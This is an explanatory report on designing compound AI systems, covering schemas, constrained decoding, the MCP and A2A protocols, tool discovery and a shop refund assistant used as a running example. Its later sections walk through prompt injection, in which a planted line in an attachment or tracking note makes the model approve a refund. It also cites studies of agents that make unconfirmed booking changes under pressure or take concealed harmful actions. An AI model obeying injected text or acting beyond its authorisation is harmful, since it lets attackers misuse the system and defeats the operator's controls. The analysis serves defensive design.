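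Tran and Kiela tested five multi-agent designs, with models from three families, on questions that require linking several facts. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, against 38.8% for the best team design, a debate. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams were ahead at 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning. On the harder set of questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, debate also beat the ordinary single agent, by 47.0% to 41.9%. Asking the single agent to analyse the question at more length raised its score to 45.5%.

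The single agent stayed ahead when irrelevant sentences were merely added to the context, but a chain of agents clearly beat it when 70% of the context's tokens were replaced with random ones. All of these tests used text alone, without tools, so they are better evidence about reasoning than about agents that act.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies and found that whether teams of agents came out ahead often depended on what they were compared with. In a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, for example, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate among five agents 71.5%, but a vote on the five agents' first answers, before any debate, was right 74.7% of the time. Across the studies that allowed both comparisons, teams beat a single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the teams were compared with several independent answers. Six of the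 nine studies were sceptical audits, so these figures don't show how often teams fail in general.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists three situations in which communication can still raise accuracy: the agents hold different evidence, an outside check such as a software test can reject bad revisions, or the agents make different mistakes. Even different evidence may not be enough. In his experiment, five copies of a small model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) were all given some clues that favoured a wrong candidate, while the clues that favoured the right one were divided among them. After debating, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing at random among the four candidates. All five agents mentioned their private clues in only 6% of cases. One call to the same model with every clue in its context was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.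 Stronger models may share information better, but the experiment shows how much accuracy can fall when work is divided unnecessarily.

### Do better models make the structure unnecessary?

Some developers expect compound design to be temporary. They see the added structure as a way to make up for a model's weaknesses, and they expect it to become a needless expense once the next model no longer has those weaknesses.

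Models have absorbed only some of the work once divided among components. Anthropic describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, only to find that a better prompt for one agent worked as well. It also reports that strong models such as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly judge their subagents' work without a separate verifier. Developers used to have to split up an agent when its context filled or it had more than about 20 tools. Now software can compress the agent's history, or let it search for tools as it needs them, which can cut token use by up to 85%. Both techniques still run outside the model, so this part of the structure has moved from a team of agents into the software around a single agent, known as its harness.

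Evidence from successive models is less clear. Tran and Kiela tested a single agent and a chain of agents on a series of Gemini versions. Both improved, but the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead, so the chain had no early advantage for better models to erase. Cemri and colleagues, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), thought better models would not be enough, because even organisations of capable people fail when their structure is flawed. Contrary to the prediction, Cognition added agents as models improved. A better model needs less help with a given task, but it also writes clearer instructions for other agents and reads their reports more carefully. Developers can therefore drop a particular chain or critic and still find uses for division on harder tasks.

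### Structure that serves another purpose

Apart from getting better results, developers also separate components to control access, save money or keep records, and those reasons still apply when models become more capable.

Even if the shop's drafting model always made the right decision on the information it had, the shop would still need the retriever, because the refund policy can change after the model is trained. It would also want software to limit payments, since customers can lie, and it would need a record to show an accountant. Sending simple questions to a cheaper model would make sense as long as prices differed. The shop could most easily remove the checking model, unless a rule required a second approval. Anthropic makes the same exception, saying that verifiers remain useful where a developer wants to enforce a checkpoint.

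Some of this work has to be repeated for every new model. In remarks published by Anthropic, Yan said Cognition keeps a large set of tests so that swapping in a new model doesn't break behaviour its users like.

None of these purposes requires several agents. A single agent whose payment tool stays blocked until ordinary code has checked the amount is more firmly limited than five agents that share a login. This matters for the AI-services model because Drexler expected the advantages of specialisation to keep systems divided. Where one model does as well as a team, developers have a reason to merge the parts, and merging them removes any isolation the division provided. If the shop adopts a better drafting model and therefore removes the checker from its refund assistant, it also removes the block on unapproved payments, unless it writes a new condition to replace it.

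## Should components exchange typed data or plain language?

Software can block a bad payment only if it can find the amount in the message that requests it. Suppose the refund assistant's drafting model sends its decision as a paragraph:

> The kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked nine days ago, so it counts as damaged and we should return the full £38. The customer also says it burned her hand, and she isn't sure whether the crack was there when she opened the box.

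It could instead send typed data, which means named fields that each hold a fixed kind of value:

```json
{"order_number": "4471", "amount_pence": 3800, "reason": "damaged"}
```

A few lines of code can compare 3,800 pence with the price in the order record and refuse the payment if they differ. To check the paragraph, the shop would need software to work out which number is the amount, or another model to read it. But the fields leave out the burn and the customer's doubt about the crack.

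### What a schema can check

The fields above are in JSON, a common text format for structured data. JSON Schema is a language for describing what such data may contain. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) explains that a schema can set the type of each field, the length of a list or a pattern that text must match. The shop's schema might require all three fields and forbid any others. It might accept only four digits as an order number, a whole number from 1 to 50,000 as an amount, and "damaged", "late" or "wrong item" as a reason. Software using this schema would reject "thirty-eight pounds" as an amount, but it would accept 3,800 pence for an order that cost £12, because the schema doesn't contain the shop's prices.

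Software can apply a schema after the model has finished, by rejecting an invalid message and asking for another. Constrained decoding applies it while the model is writing. For each new token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then does the following:

1. It works out which tokens could continue a valid message.
2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
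3. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token, adds it to the message and starts again.

Suppose the message has reached the amount, and the model gives "3" a probability of 50%, "£" 30% and "9" 20%. The schema requires a number, so the software removes "£". The probability of "3" rises to 71% and that of "9" to 29%. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this step, slightly simplified here, as

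$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)$$

where $P(s_t)$ is the model's probability for token $s_t$ given the text so far, and $V_C$ is the set of tokens the schema allows at that point. The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.7 in the example. Nothing in the calculation favours the right digit over the wrong one.

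How well this works depends on the software. Geng and colleagues tested six constrained-decoding engines on thousands of real schemas, and the best engine handled about twice as many as the worst. The library that connects an application to a model matters too. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues, 2026) tested six Python set-ups on 300 business tasks, using the same model and schemas for each. Three almost always returned valid data, but the other three failed so often that only 68% of outputs across all six were valid.

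### Valid messages that are wrong

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a calendar assistant for a 30-minute meeting with Leo. The model returned the right date, time, person and topic, but a duration of 180 minutes. The schema required the duration to be a whole number of at least 1, so the message was valid and a calendar would have booked three hours.

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measured how common such errors are using 300 restaurant orders, each with one correct result. Four models took the orders, first with a prompt that asked for JSON and then with an enforced schema. With the schema enforced, every message was valid.

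| Model | Correct, JSON requested | Correct, schema enforced | Accepted an order it should have stopped, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 83.0% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

One customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles, and Gemma accepted the order. Another wanted two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and Qwen ordered avocado in both. The scoring was strict enough to count leaving out a default size as an error, so the last column is a better guide to harm. These models are well behind the best of 2026. Stronger models will make fewer of these mistakes, but a schema won't catch the rest.

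Li recommends a second check against the menu and the allergy rules, with a question to the customer if the order fails. The equivalent for the refund assistant is to compare the refund with the order record. That would stop a £380 refund for a £38 kettle, but not a refund for "damaged" goods when the customer had changed her mind, because both the fields and the record would look normal.

Tool calls can also be valid in form but wrong in content. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that two models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcing a schema didn't change how many were correct (about 55% for each). Enforcing it raised a third model's valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. A schema also doesn't determine whether a model should make a call. One of the models, Mistral-7B, called a function in more than half of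 the cases where none was appropriate.

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of three ways to give an agent the same information about its tools: prose, schemas, and schemas with detailed error messages. With schemas instead of prose, the average number of malformed calls fell from 5.39 to 3.72, and the average number of valid calls that failed during execution fell from 0.54 to zero. But valid calls that didn't advance the task rose from 0.93 to 3.03. The total across all three kinds barely changed, from about 6.9 to 6.8, so schemas seem mainly to have replaced malformed calls with valid but useless ones. Adding detailed error messages made no further difference to these averages.

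The study was small, with one model of 0.5 billion parameters, eight troubleshooting tasks and 276 scored runs. None of the runs completed its task, so the results can't show whether schemas help a capable agent succeed.

### Do schemas make models reason worse?

Enforcing a format may change the answer as well as its form. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats could worsen models' performance on reasoning tasks but improve it on classification, possibly because a list of permitted answers allows fewer kinds of error. The models they tested are now old, but studies from 2026 still disagree about how large the loss is and what causes it.

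Ray found that in three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, enforcing a schema instead of just asking for JSON raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but cut correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Many of the lost correct answers had been in broken JSON that a program couldn't use, so the share of answers that were both correct and usable barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Ray's calendar test is harder to dismiss. The requests were always valid, whether or not the software enforced the schema, but enforcing it reduced the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Of the 104 incorrect requests made under enforcement, 102 had only the duration wrong. The cause may therefore be narrow, such as how this one model writes numbers under a constraint, rather than a general loss of reasoning.

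Two studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached opposite conclusions. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found a statistically significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format. In 36 of these, the request alone was enough to produce the effect. Most of the recent closed models it tested lost little or nothing.

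Verma found that most of the loss in accuracy came from enforcing the format. On grade-school maths problems, asking for JSON improved two models' accuracy and lowered the third's by 3.4 percentage points. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b (a noisier result) and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen and colleagues argued in October 2026 that enforcement can't reduce accuracy if nothing else changes. Their proof holds the prompt, the expected format and the model's reasoning fixed, and assumes that the schema allows the correct answer $Y^*$. The probability of producing that answer under the constraint is then

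$$P_C(Y^*) = \frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y^*)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and each $Z_t$ is at most 1. Removing invalid continuations leaves more probability for the right one. In their tests of open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, enforcement matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and format stayed the same.

Their largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from ruling out impossible answers. For example, when a puzzle asked for the last letters of four words, the schema accepted only four-letter answers. Such a schema contains information about the answer as well as its format, so these gains don't carry over to a schema that accepts any text.

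The proof also doesn't cover a grammar that restricts the reasoning itself, which may explain Verma's 25-point loss. A model that has to fill in fields immediately may do less working before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports an extreme case with GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. The model got 60% right when it could write freely and 10% when it had to reply with a tool call, because it wrote almost no working before the call.

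Fan argues that how much accuracy a model loses depends on its spare capacity. On the same kind of problem, a detailed JSON format made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored about 89% with or without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, largely because its longer answers hit the limit on output tokens. GPT-4o-mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%, and a higher limit didn't help. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on very hard competition problems, a difference of only seven answers. Lee and colleagues found no loss for the same Haiku model on other maths problems, so a result for one task and format doesn't necessarily hold for others, even with the same model.

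The studies agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason freely and format only the result. This recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's in Fan's experiments. A developer can make a second model call for the formatting, which uses more tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a single call, in which the software waits until the model signals that it has finished reasoning and then enforces the schema on the final answer. With this method, Llama 3 8B answered 77.9% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 48.9% when the schema also covered the reasoning. The choice of signal matters, because if the software switches at the first opening brace, a brace in the model's working can cut the reasoning short.

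The shop can use the same method without widening the payment tool's interface. The drafting model writes its reasoning and then the fields, and the orchestrator sends only the fields to the payment tool.

### Controlling the order of messages

A schema describes one message at a time, so in the agent version of the refund assistant, the model could send a valid payment request before anything had checked the decision.

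Programming-language researchers developed session types, which describe the order of messages in a conversation, such as "send an integer, receive a yes or no, end". Software can check in advance that a program will follow a session type. Nobody can check a language model that way, so software has to enforce the order while the model runs.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that limits an agent's actions according to its current state. The developer defines a set of states, the actions allowed in each, and the state that each action leads to. In the paper's refund example, the agent can only verify the customer's identity at first. If verification succeeds, the agent can propose a refund, which a person must approve or reject. At every turn the library offers the model only the tools allowed in the current state, and it rejects any other call before the tool runs. It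 also rejects designs with dead ends, and modified agents that would reach a refund without the steps the original agent required.

Sikaroudi tested the approach on 50 airline customer-service tasks. The airline's policy required an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking, and the simulated customers first pushed back with "just do it and stop asking". A standard agent, which had the rule only in its prompt, made unconfirmed changes in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent made none, and the two agents didn't differ significantly in how many tasks they completed. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with a violation still received full marks because the benchmark checked the final state of the bookings, not whether the customer had agreed.

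Concordat's perfect record is partly a result of how Sikaroudi measured it. The library and the scoring both checked for a word such as "yes" in the customer's last message, so both would accept "yes, but not that one". The standard agent's failures are stronger evidence, but they appeared only under pressure, and neither agent broke the rule with cooperative customers. Controlling the order of steps also doesn't check their content, so an agent can follow every step and still propose the wrong amount.

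### What plain language carries

Whoever designs a set of fields has to predict what the receiving component will need. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) give an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which one the shop delivered. If two types are equally likely and each agent may report only the probability of a match, both will always report 50%, and their reports won't show whether the customer got the right connector. In their experiment on matching orders to products, combining exact probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the underlying facts gave it in all 60.

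A list of permitted values can also hide doubt. The customer with the cracked kettle isn't sure when it broke, but constrained decoding still forces the model to choose "damaged", "late" or "wrong item". The shop could add "unclear" and send those cases to staff. But it couldn't list every possible complication, whereas a plain-language message can mention the burned hand without a field designed for it. People can also read such a message without knowing what the fields mean.

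Protocols for connecting agents differ in how much they rely on this flexibility. *The Cost of a Hop* (2026) describes the Natural Language Interaction Protocol as built around natural language, and Agent-to-Agent (A2A) as built around structured messages for delegating tasks.

Many designs combine typed data and plain language. Decades ago, the agent languages KQML and FIPA-ACL wrapped a message's content in typed fields that gave its routing details and purpose (Li, Liu and Liu, *VST*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* proposes a similar format for language models, with a sender, a receiver, a purpose such as "inform" or "request", and a field for free text. In one arrangement in *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of agents, software writes one line giving the agent's position and goal and another giving its observations, and the model adds one short sentence. The software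 rejects messages with invented quantities or unsupported coordinates. Checks like these don't make free text safe, since any text field can carry hostile instructions.

### What an inspector can verify

Typed messages don't necessarily help the receiving component understand more. Li and colleagues tested a component that predicts other agents' advice in a system for finding trading signals. It did as well with free text as with typed messages that held the same information. The types did make it possible to check messages against a schema, replay an exchange exactly and control which agent sees which field.

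For the refund assistant, an inspector's options depend on the interface:

| Interface | What ordinary software can verify | What it can't verify |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | Who sent it, to whom and when | Whether the decision is complete or correct |
| Fields with a schema | Every required field is there and has a permitted value | Whether the values are right |
| Fields compared with the order record | The order exists, the amount matches and nobody has refunded it before | Whether the kettle arrived cracked |
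| Typed session | The required steps happened in the required order | Whether each step reached the right result |

These checks all rely on messages that software can read. Some developers instead let models exchange internal numerical representations, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls latent communication. The checks wouldn't work on these messages, and a person couldn't understand them either.

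The shop can have most of the benefits of both forms by sending the fields to the payment tool and the paragraph to its staff. But the same model writes both, and they may not match. If the paragraph gives the amount as £38 and the field contains 38,000 pence, a member of staff who reads only the paragraph will approve a payment of £380. The approval screen should show the amount from the field, because the payment tool will use that amount.

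## How do components find and call one another?

Two components can exchange messages once their developers have agreed on a schema. But before the refund assistant can use a courier's software, someone also has to find out what that software offers and get permission to use it. Developers used to write a separate connector for each pair of application and tool, so $M$ applications and $N$ tools could need up to $M \times N$ connectors. If all the applications and tools follow one protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging requests and results, about $M + N$ connectors are enough. With 20 applications and 50 tools, that means about 70 connectors instead of up to 1,000.

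The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, has become the usual way to connect models to tools. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that MCP standardises "interoperability rather than meaning". For example, it specifies how an application requests a parcel's status from a courier's server, but not what the courier means by "delivered".

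### Listing and calling tools

The *Architecture* (2026) page of the Model Context Protocol's official specification defines three roles. The host is the application that uses the model, such as the shop's assistant. A server offers tools and can run on the same computer as the host or belong to another company. The host creates a client for each server, and each client communicates only with its own server.

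The client first requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema, and the host adds these to the model's context. Tool calls then work as usual, except that the client passes each one to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

A courier's definition of a tracking tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "track_parcel",
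  "description": "Get the current status of a parcel",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"tracking_number": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["tracking_number"]
  }
}
```

If the tool runs into a problem, such as a date in the past, the server explains it in the result so that the model can correct the input and try again. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. An application can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still let the model call tools unsupervised.

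Under the specification, each server should receive only the information it needs, while the full conversation stays with the host. This resembles Drexler's idea of controlling what reaches each component, but the host has to enforce it. If a tool accepts free text, the model can copy the customer's whole complaint into it.

Authorization is optional. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a protected remote server rejects any request without an access token and directs the client to where it can get one. After the user logs in there and approves the request, the client attaches the token to every later message. Each token works with only one server and carries scopes, which might let the shop read shipment records but not book deliveries. If a call needs a wider scope, the server specifies it and the client can request a new token.

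The current version of MCP, dated 2026-07-28, removed sessions, so each request carries all the protocol information needed to process it. It also requires each web request to include the tool's name in a header, so a company's gateway can block calls to a particular tool without reading the rest of the message. This makes Drexler's proposed alarm for unexpected service calls easier to build, provided the tools' names accurately describe what they do.

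In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation. The new foundation's founding members include Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. MCP's lead maintainers reported nearly half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits for building clients and servers (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The 2026-07-28 Specification*). Automated systems download such kits repeatedly, so the number of working applications is much smaller. The maintainers also promised to keep any deprecated feature for at least twelve months, which gives developers time to adapt.

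### Delegating a task to another agent

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for handing over work such as investigating a lost parcel. Unlike looking up a parcel, which takes a second, an investigation may take days, and the courier may need a photograph or a signed statement along the way.

Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that an agent advertises itself with an agent card, a file at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists the agent's skills, the addresses where it accepts requests and how to log in. For example, a shop's agent can send a courier's agent a message describing a job. The courier's agent can reply at once or open a task, which has its own identifier.

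The task then moves through named states. It starts as submitted, becomes working, and ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. It can also pause until the shop supplies more information or authorization. The shop's agent can check the state from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give the courier a web address to notify.

A caller using an MCP tool chooses a named function and fills in its inputs, while a caller using A2A describes a job and lets another agent work out how to do it. The A2A caller can't see that agent's model, memory, tools or plan, so it must judge the work by the task's reported states and final output. A2A suits an investigation that the shop couldn't specify in advance, but it leaves the shop much less to inspect.

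The two protocols are already starting to overlap. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) describes an MCP extension in which a server returns a task identifier for a long job, and the client checks its progress or supplies missing input. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) classified nine protocols in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*. They expect short-term pressure to combine tool use with communication between agents, but several layered protocols in the long run, because a single protocol is unlikely to be the most versatile, efficient and easy to adopt all at once.

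Google launched A2A in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version came out in March 2026, and in August A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports support from more than 150 organisations. Huawei, for example, uses A2A to connect its phone assistant, Celia, with agents inside apps. An organisation can support a standard without using it much, so the number of supporters is a poor guide to how much work agents delegate through A2A.

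### Using a tool that nobody tested

Suppose the shop builds the agent version of its refund assistant and lets it search a catalogue of outside tools. A customer writes that a lamp never arrived. The order record contains a tracking number from a courier whose software the assistant's designers never tried.

MCP specifies how to query a server but doesn't locate the right one, so the agent needs a registry. Li and colleagues put the number of servers in MCP's community registry at around 10,000. A2A has no standard registry, and Ghumare notes that companies with many agents have to build or buy their own. The shop's registry might therefore be a public list or a shorter one that its staff maintain.

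| Step | What happens | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent looks for "track parcel" and finds the courier's server | Whether anyone has checked the catalogue entry |
| List | The server returns the definition of `track_parcel` | Whether the tool's code matches its description |
| Authorise | The shop obtains a token for reading shipment records | Whether the courier keeps or shares what it receives |
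| Call | The client sends a tracking number in the required form | Whether the tool is suitable for settling disputes |
| Result | The server returns the status "delivered" | What "delivered" means to this courier |

The agent refuses the refund because the parcel is marked as delivered. But this courier marks a parcel as delivered when it reaches a collection point, and the lamp is still on a shelf there. Every message has the right form, the server is genuine and the shop has permission to use it. A designer who had tried the tool on a few real parcels might have noticed the problem.

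Even the assurances about identity and permission depend on optional features. A2A allows an agent to sign its card, which lets a client detect whether anyone has altered the card but not whether the service is any good. Ghumare warns that the client must also decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the signing key.

MCP servers can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but a Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post stresses that these labels are hints. A server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for companies that need a guarantee.

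A tool's risk depends on which other tools the agent has, according to the same post. The tracking tool looks harmless by itself. But if its results include notes from strangers, and the agent can also read customers' addresses and send email, an attacker may be able to use the notes to make the agent email those addresses out. No single server's definition would reveal this danger, and the shop may have approved each tool at a different time.

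### Do the tools match their descriptions?

A model chooses a tool by its definition, because it can't see the code behind it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested how far those definitions can be relied on. They count a tool $T$ as inconsistent if

$$(\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \;\lor\; (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

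where $\Phi$ is what the tool does for its user and $\Psi$ is its set of side effects. The first condition covers a tool that does more, less or something other than its description claims. The second covers undisclosed effects. In one of their examples, a weather tool returns the forecast but also stores the city in the user's profile and sends it to an analytics service.

Shi and colleagues used language models to compare the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers, and classified 9.93% of the tools as inconsistent. The exact rate is uncertain because it depends on the models' judgements. About 35% of the servers had at least one inconsistent tool, although a small minority of servers accounted for most of the cases. The most common fault was a description that claimed abilities the code didn't have. Some attackers write malicious descriptions, but many mismatches have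 innocent causes, such as a programmer changing the code and forgetting to update the description. These mismatches could also mislead the shop.

Many public servers are also experiments that nobody intends to maintain. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) started from 13,555 code repositories that implement an MCP server. Only 470 passed its initial filters, and a manual review reduced these to 279. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) downloaded 1,461 server packages and kept the 515 that it could deploy. These numbers cover servers that anyone can publish. A courier's official server is probably better than average, since the courier's own customers rely on it.

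Maintained servers raise a different problem because they keep changing. The 515 servers in *MCPEvol-Bench* had 9,273 past versions, or about 18 each. The developer Steve Krouse, whom Willison quotes, sees the freedom to change a server as an advantage of MCP. Changing an ordinary interface breaks programs that other people wrote for it, whereas a model rereads the tool's definition and can adapt. That works when the definition changes along with the code. If the courier changes what "delivered" means but doesn't update the definition, the model can't learn of the change from it, and the shop's earlier tests no longer apply.

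### Choosing from a large catalogue

Adding tools gives an agent more abilities, but it also makes the right tool harder to pick. Li and colleagues found that accuracy in choosing a tool fell from 92.4% with 15 tools to 78.2% with 640, while the share of cases in which models called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) reviews studies in which accuracy also fell when catalogues grew and when developers added tools that closely resembled existing ones. The shop could easily end up with such similar tools, since every courier it uses might offer one named `track_parcel`. MCP recommends unique names only within a server, so the host has to tell the couriers' tools apart.

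Large tool catalogues may not fit in a model's context. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, had room for about 125 of Alibaba's cloud-computing tools, but just one of the company's security services needed more than 921.

The usual remedy is to retrieve tools much as RAG retrieves documents. Li and colleagues built a gateway that compares the request with each tool's name and description, then shows the model a short list. From a catalogue of 3,616 tools, a list of 15 included the right one 98.2% of the time. The model's final choice was correct 81.6% of the time, so most errors probably happened after the search had found the right tool.

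A search that matches tool descriptions to the request can also miss tools that the task needs first. Creating a load balancer, which spreads traffic among servers, requires a network, but a request for a load balancer may not mention one. With 3,616 tools, ordinary retrieval found every prerequisite for only 24.5% of requests. Letting the model search for the missing tools raised this to 56.1%. The gateway reached 100% by using the schemas to work out beforehand which tools depend on the output of others.

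*Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) addresses cases where a system can't tell from the descriptions which of several tools will advance the task. Its method tries the candidates in separate branches, inspects what they return and then adopts one. This is a sensible way to compare two tracking tools, but trying two payment tools could send the customer two refunds unless the shop had a test account.

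### A command line instead of a catalogue

Some developers skip the catalogue and give the agent a command line, or shell, with internet access. The agent can then run existing programs or write its own requests to other companies' systems. Models' training data includes a great deal of command-line use, so they often need no description of a common program. They can read the built-in help for an unfamiliar one.

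The programmer Simon Willison found command-line programs more effective for coding and had stopped using MCP with coding agents by November 2025. One of his reasons was how much of the context MCP used. He cited an estimate that GitHub's MCP server added 93 tools and 55,000 tokens to the context, while GitHub's command-line program offered the same functions using almost no tokens.

MCP's overhead varies across newer comparisons. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) examines a widely repeated claim that MCP uses 35 times as many tokens, and notes that the people who measured this attributed it to large catalogues and many calls. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) gave agents the same abilities through both interfaces. With one model on the ALFWorld benchmark of household tasks, MCP raised the average number of model calls per task from 46.9 to 57.1. In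 another comparison, MCP lowered the average from 14.2 to 9.6 and made each call shorter, roughly halving total token use.

The two designs differ more in what they allow an agent to do. In *Stateless MCP has recaptured my interest*, Willison (2026) wrote in July that giving an agent a shell and internet access is "fraught with risk". He argued that MCP tools are easier to audit and control, and simple enough for small models on a laptop to use. In September he added that MCP makes it easier to choose which services an agent can reach, keep passwords and keys away from it, and log what it does.

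Through the courier's `track_parcel` tool, for example, the assistant can send a tracking number and receive a status. With a shell and the shop's courier password, it could also copy the password elsewhere and, if the courier's system allowed it, book deliveries or change addresses. A reviewer can understand one named tool in a few minutes but can't list everything an agent might do with a shell.

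Willison's argument holds only if the agent can't bypass the tools. He accepts that there is almost no reason to use MCP with a coding agent that already has unrestricted internet access. An MCP server can also offer a tool that runs any code it receives, which may be nearly as powerful as a shell. A developer can also restrict a shell by running it in a sandbox, blocking most of the internet and keeping passwords outside the sandbox. The control comes from these restrictions, which MCP makes convenient to apply but doesn't impose by itself.

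A November 2025 proposal from Anthropic combines the two designs. The agent writes a short program that calls MCP tools as functions, so one tool's output can pass to the next without entering the model's context. This uses fewer tokens and can keep private data away from the model, but the developer still has to restrict what the program can do.

The refund assistant's job is too narrow to need a shell, and it doesn't have to discover tools while a customer waits. The shop's developers could search the catalogue themselves, test the courier's tool on parcels whose location they know, and add it to a fixed list that the host enforces. If an order ships with a courier that isn't on the list, the assistant would pass the case to a staff member, who can phone the courier to locate the lamp.

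## Can text from one component take control of another?

Suppose the courier's tracking tool returns a free-text note along with a parcel's status, and somebody has written in the note that the order needs a refund. The shop connected the tool only to track parcels, but the drafting model receives the note in the same context as the shop's instructions and may follow both. This is prompt injection, in which a model wrongly treats text in a document, web page or tool result as an instruction, letting whoever wrote the text use any power the model has.

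### Commands and data in one context

Databases once had a similar problem. A website might build a database command by pasting a customer's entry into it, and an attacker could type an entry that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it ("find the order numbered ___") and the customer's entry separately. The database then treats the entry as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

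In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted passages or training a model to give them less authority, but he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its own. He advises developers to assume that attackers will sometimes succeed, and to use ordinary software outside the model to limit what those attackers can do.

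### From an attachment to a payment

Suppose the shop lets customers attach documents. A customer who has simply changed her mind about a kettle attaches what looks like a repairer's report. It includes an instruction for the assistant to approve the claim.

1. Software extracts the document's text and adds it to the drafting model's context.
2. The model follows the line and drafts a refund of £38 for order 4471, with the reason "damaged".
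3. The schema accepts the message, because every field has a permitted value.
4. The amount matches the order record, so that check passes too.
5. The checking model receives a draft about a damaged kettle, delivered nine days ago, and approves it.
6. The payment tool sends the money.

The payment tool never received the attachment. The injected line reached it as an ordinary value, "damaged", in a permitted field. The schema accepts that value whether it came from an honest report or a planted instruction. If the shop also showed the attachment to the checking model, that model might detect the injected line or might be misled by it too.

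The harm is small here because code limits the refund to the price of the order and the money goes back to the original card. The customer gains nothing that she couldn't have gained by lying about the kettle. The agent version is more dangerous if its model can also search all orders and send email. An attachment could then do the same damage as a stranger's note in the courier's tracking results, through an email with valid fields. If the system saved the text, the text could also affect later requests.

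### How often models follow injected instructions

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the largest of the recent tests, a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the model took a harmful action and concealed it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and the rate for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attackers could see the whole conversation, which a stranger who sends a document to a shop normally couldn't.

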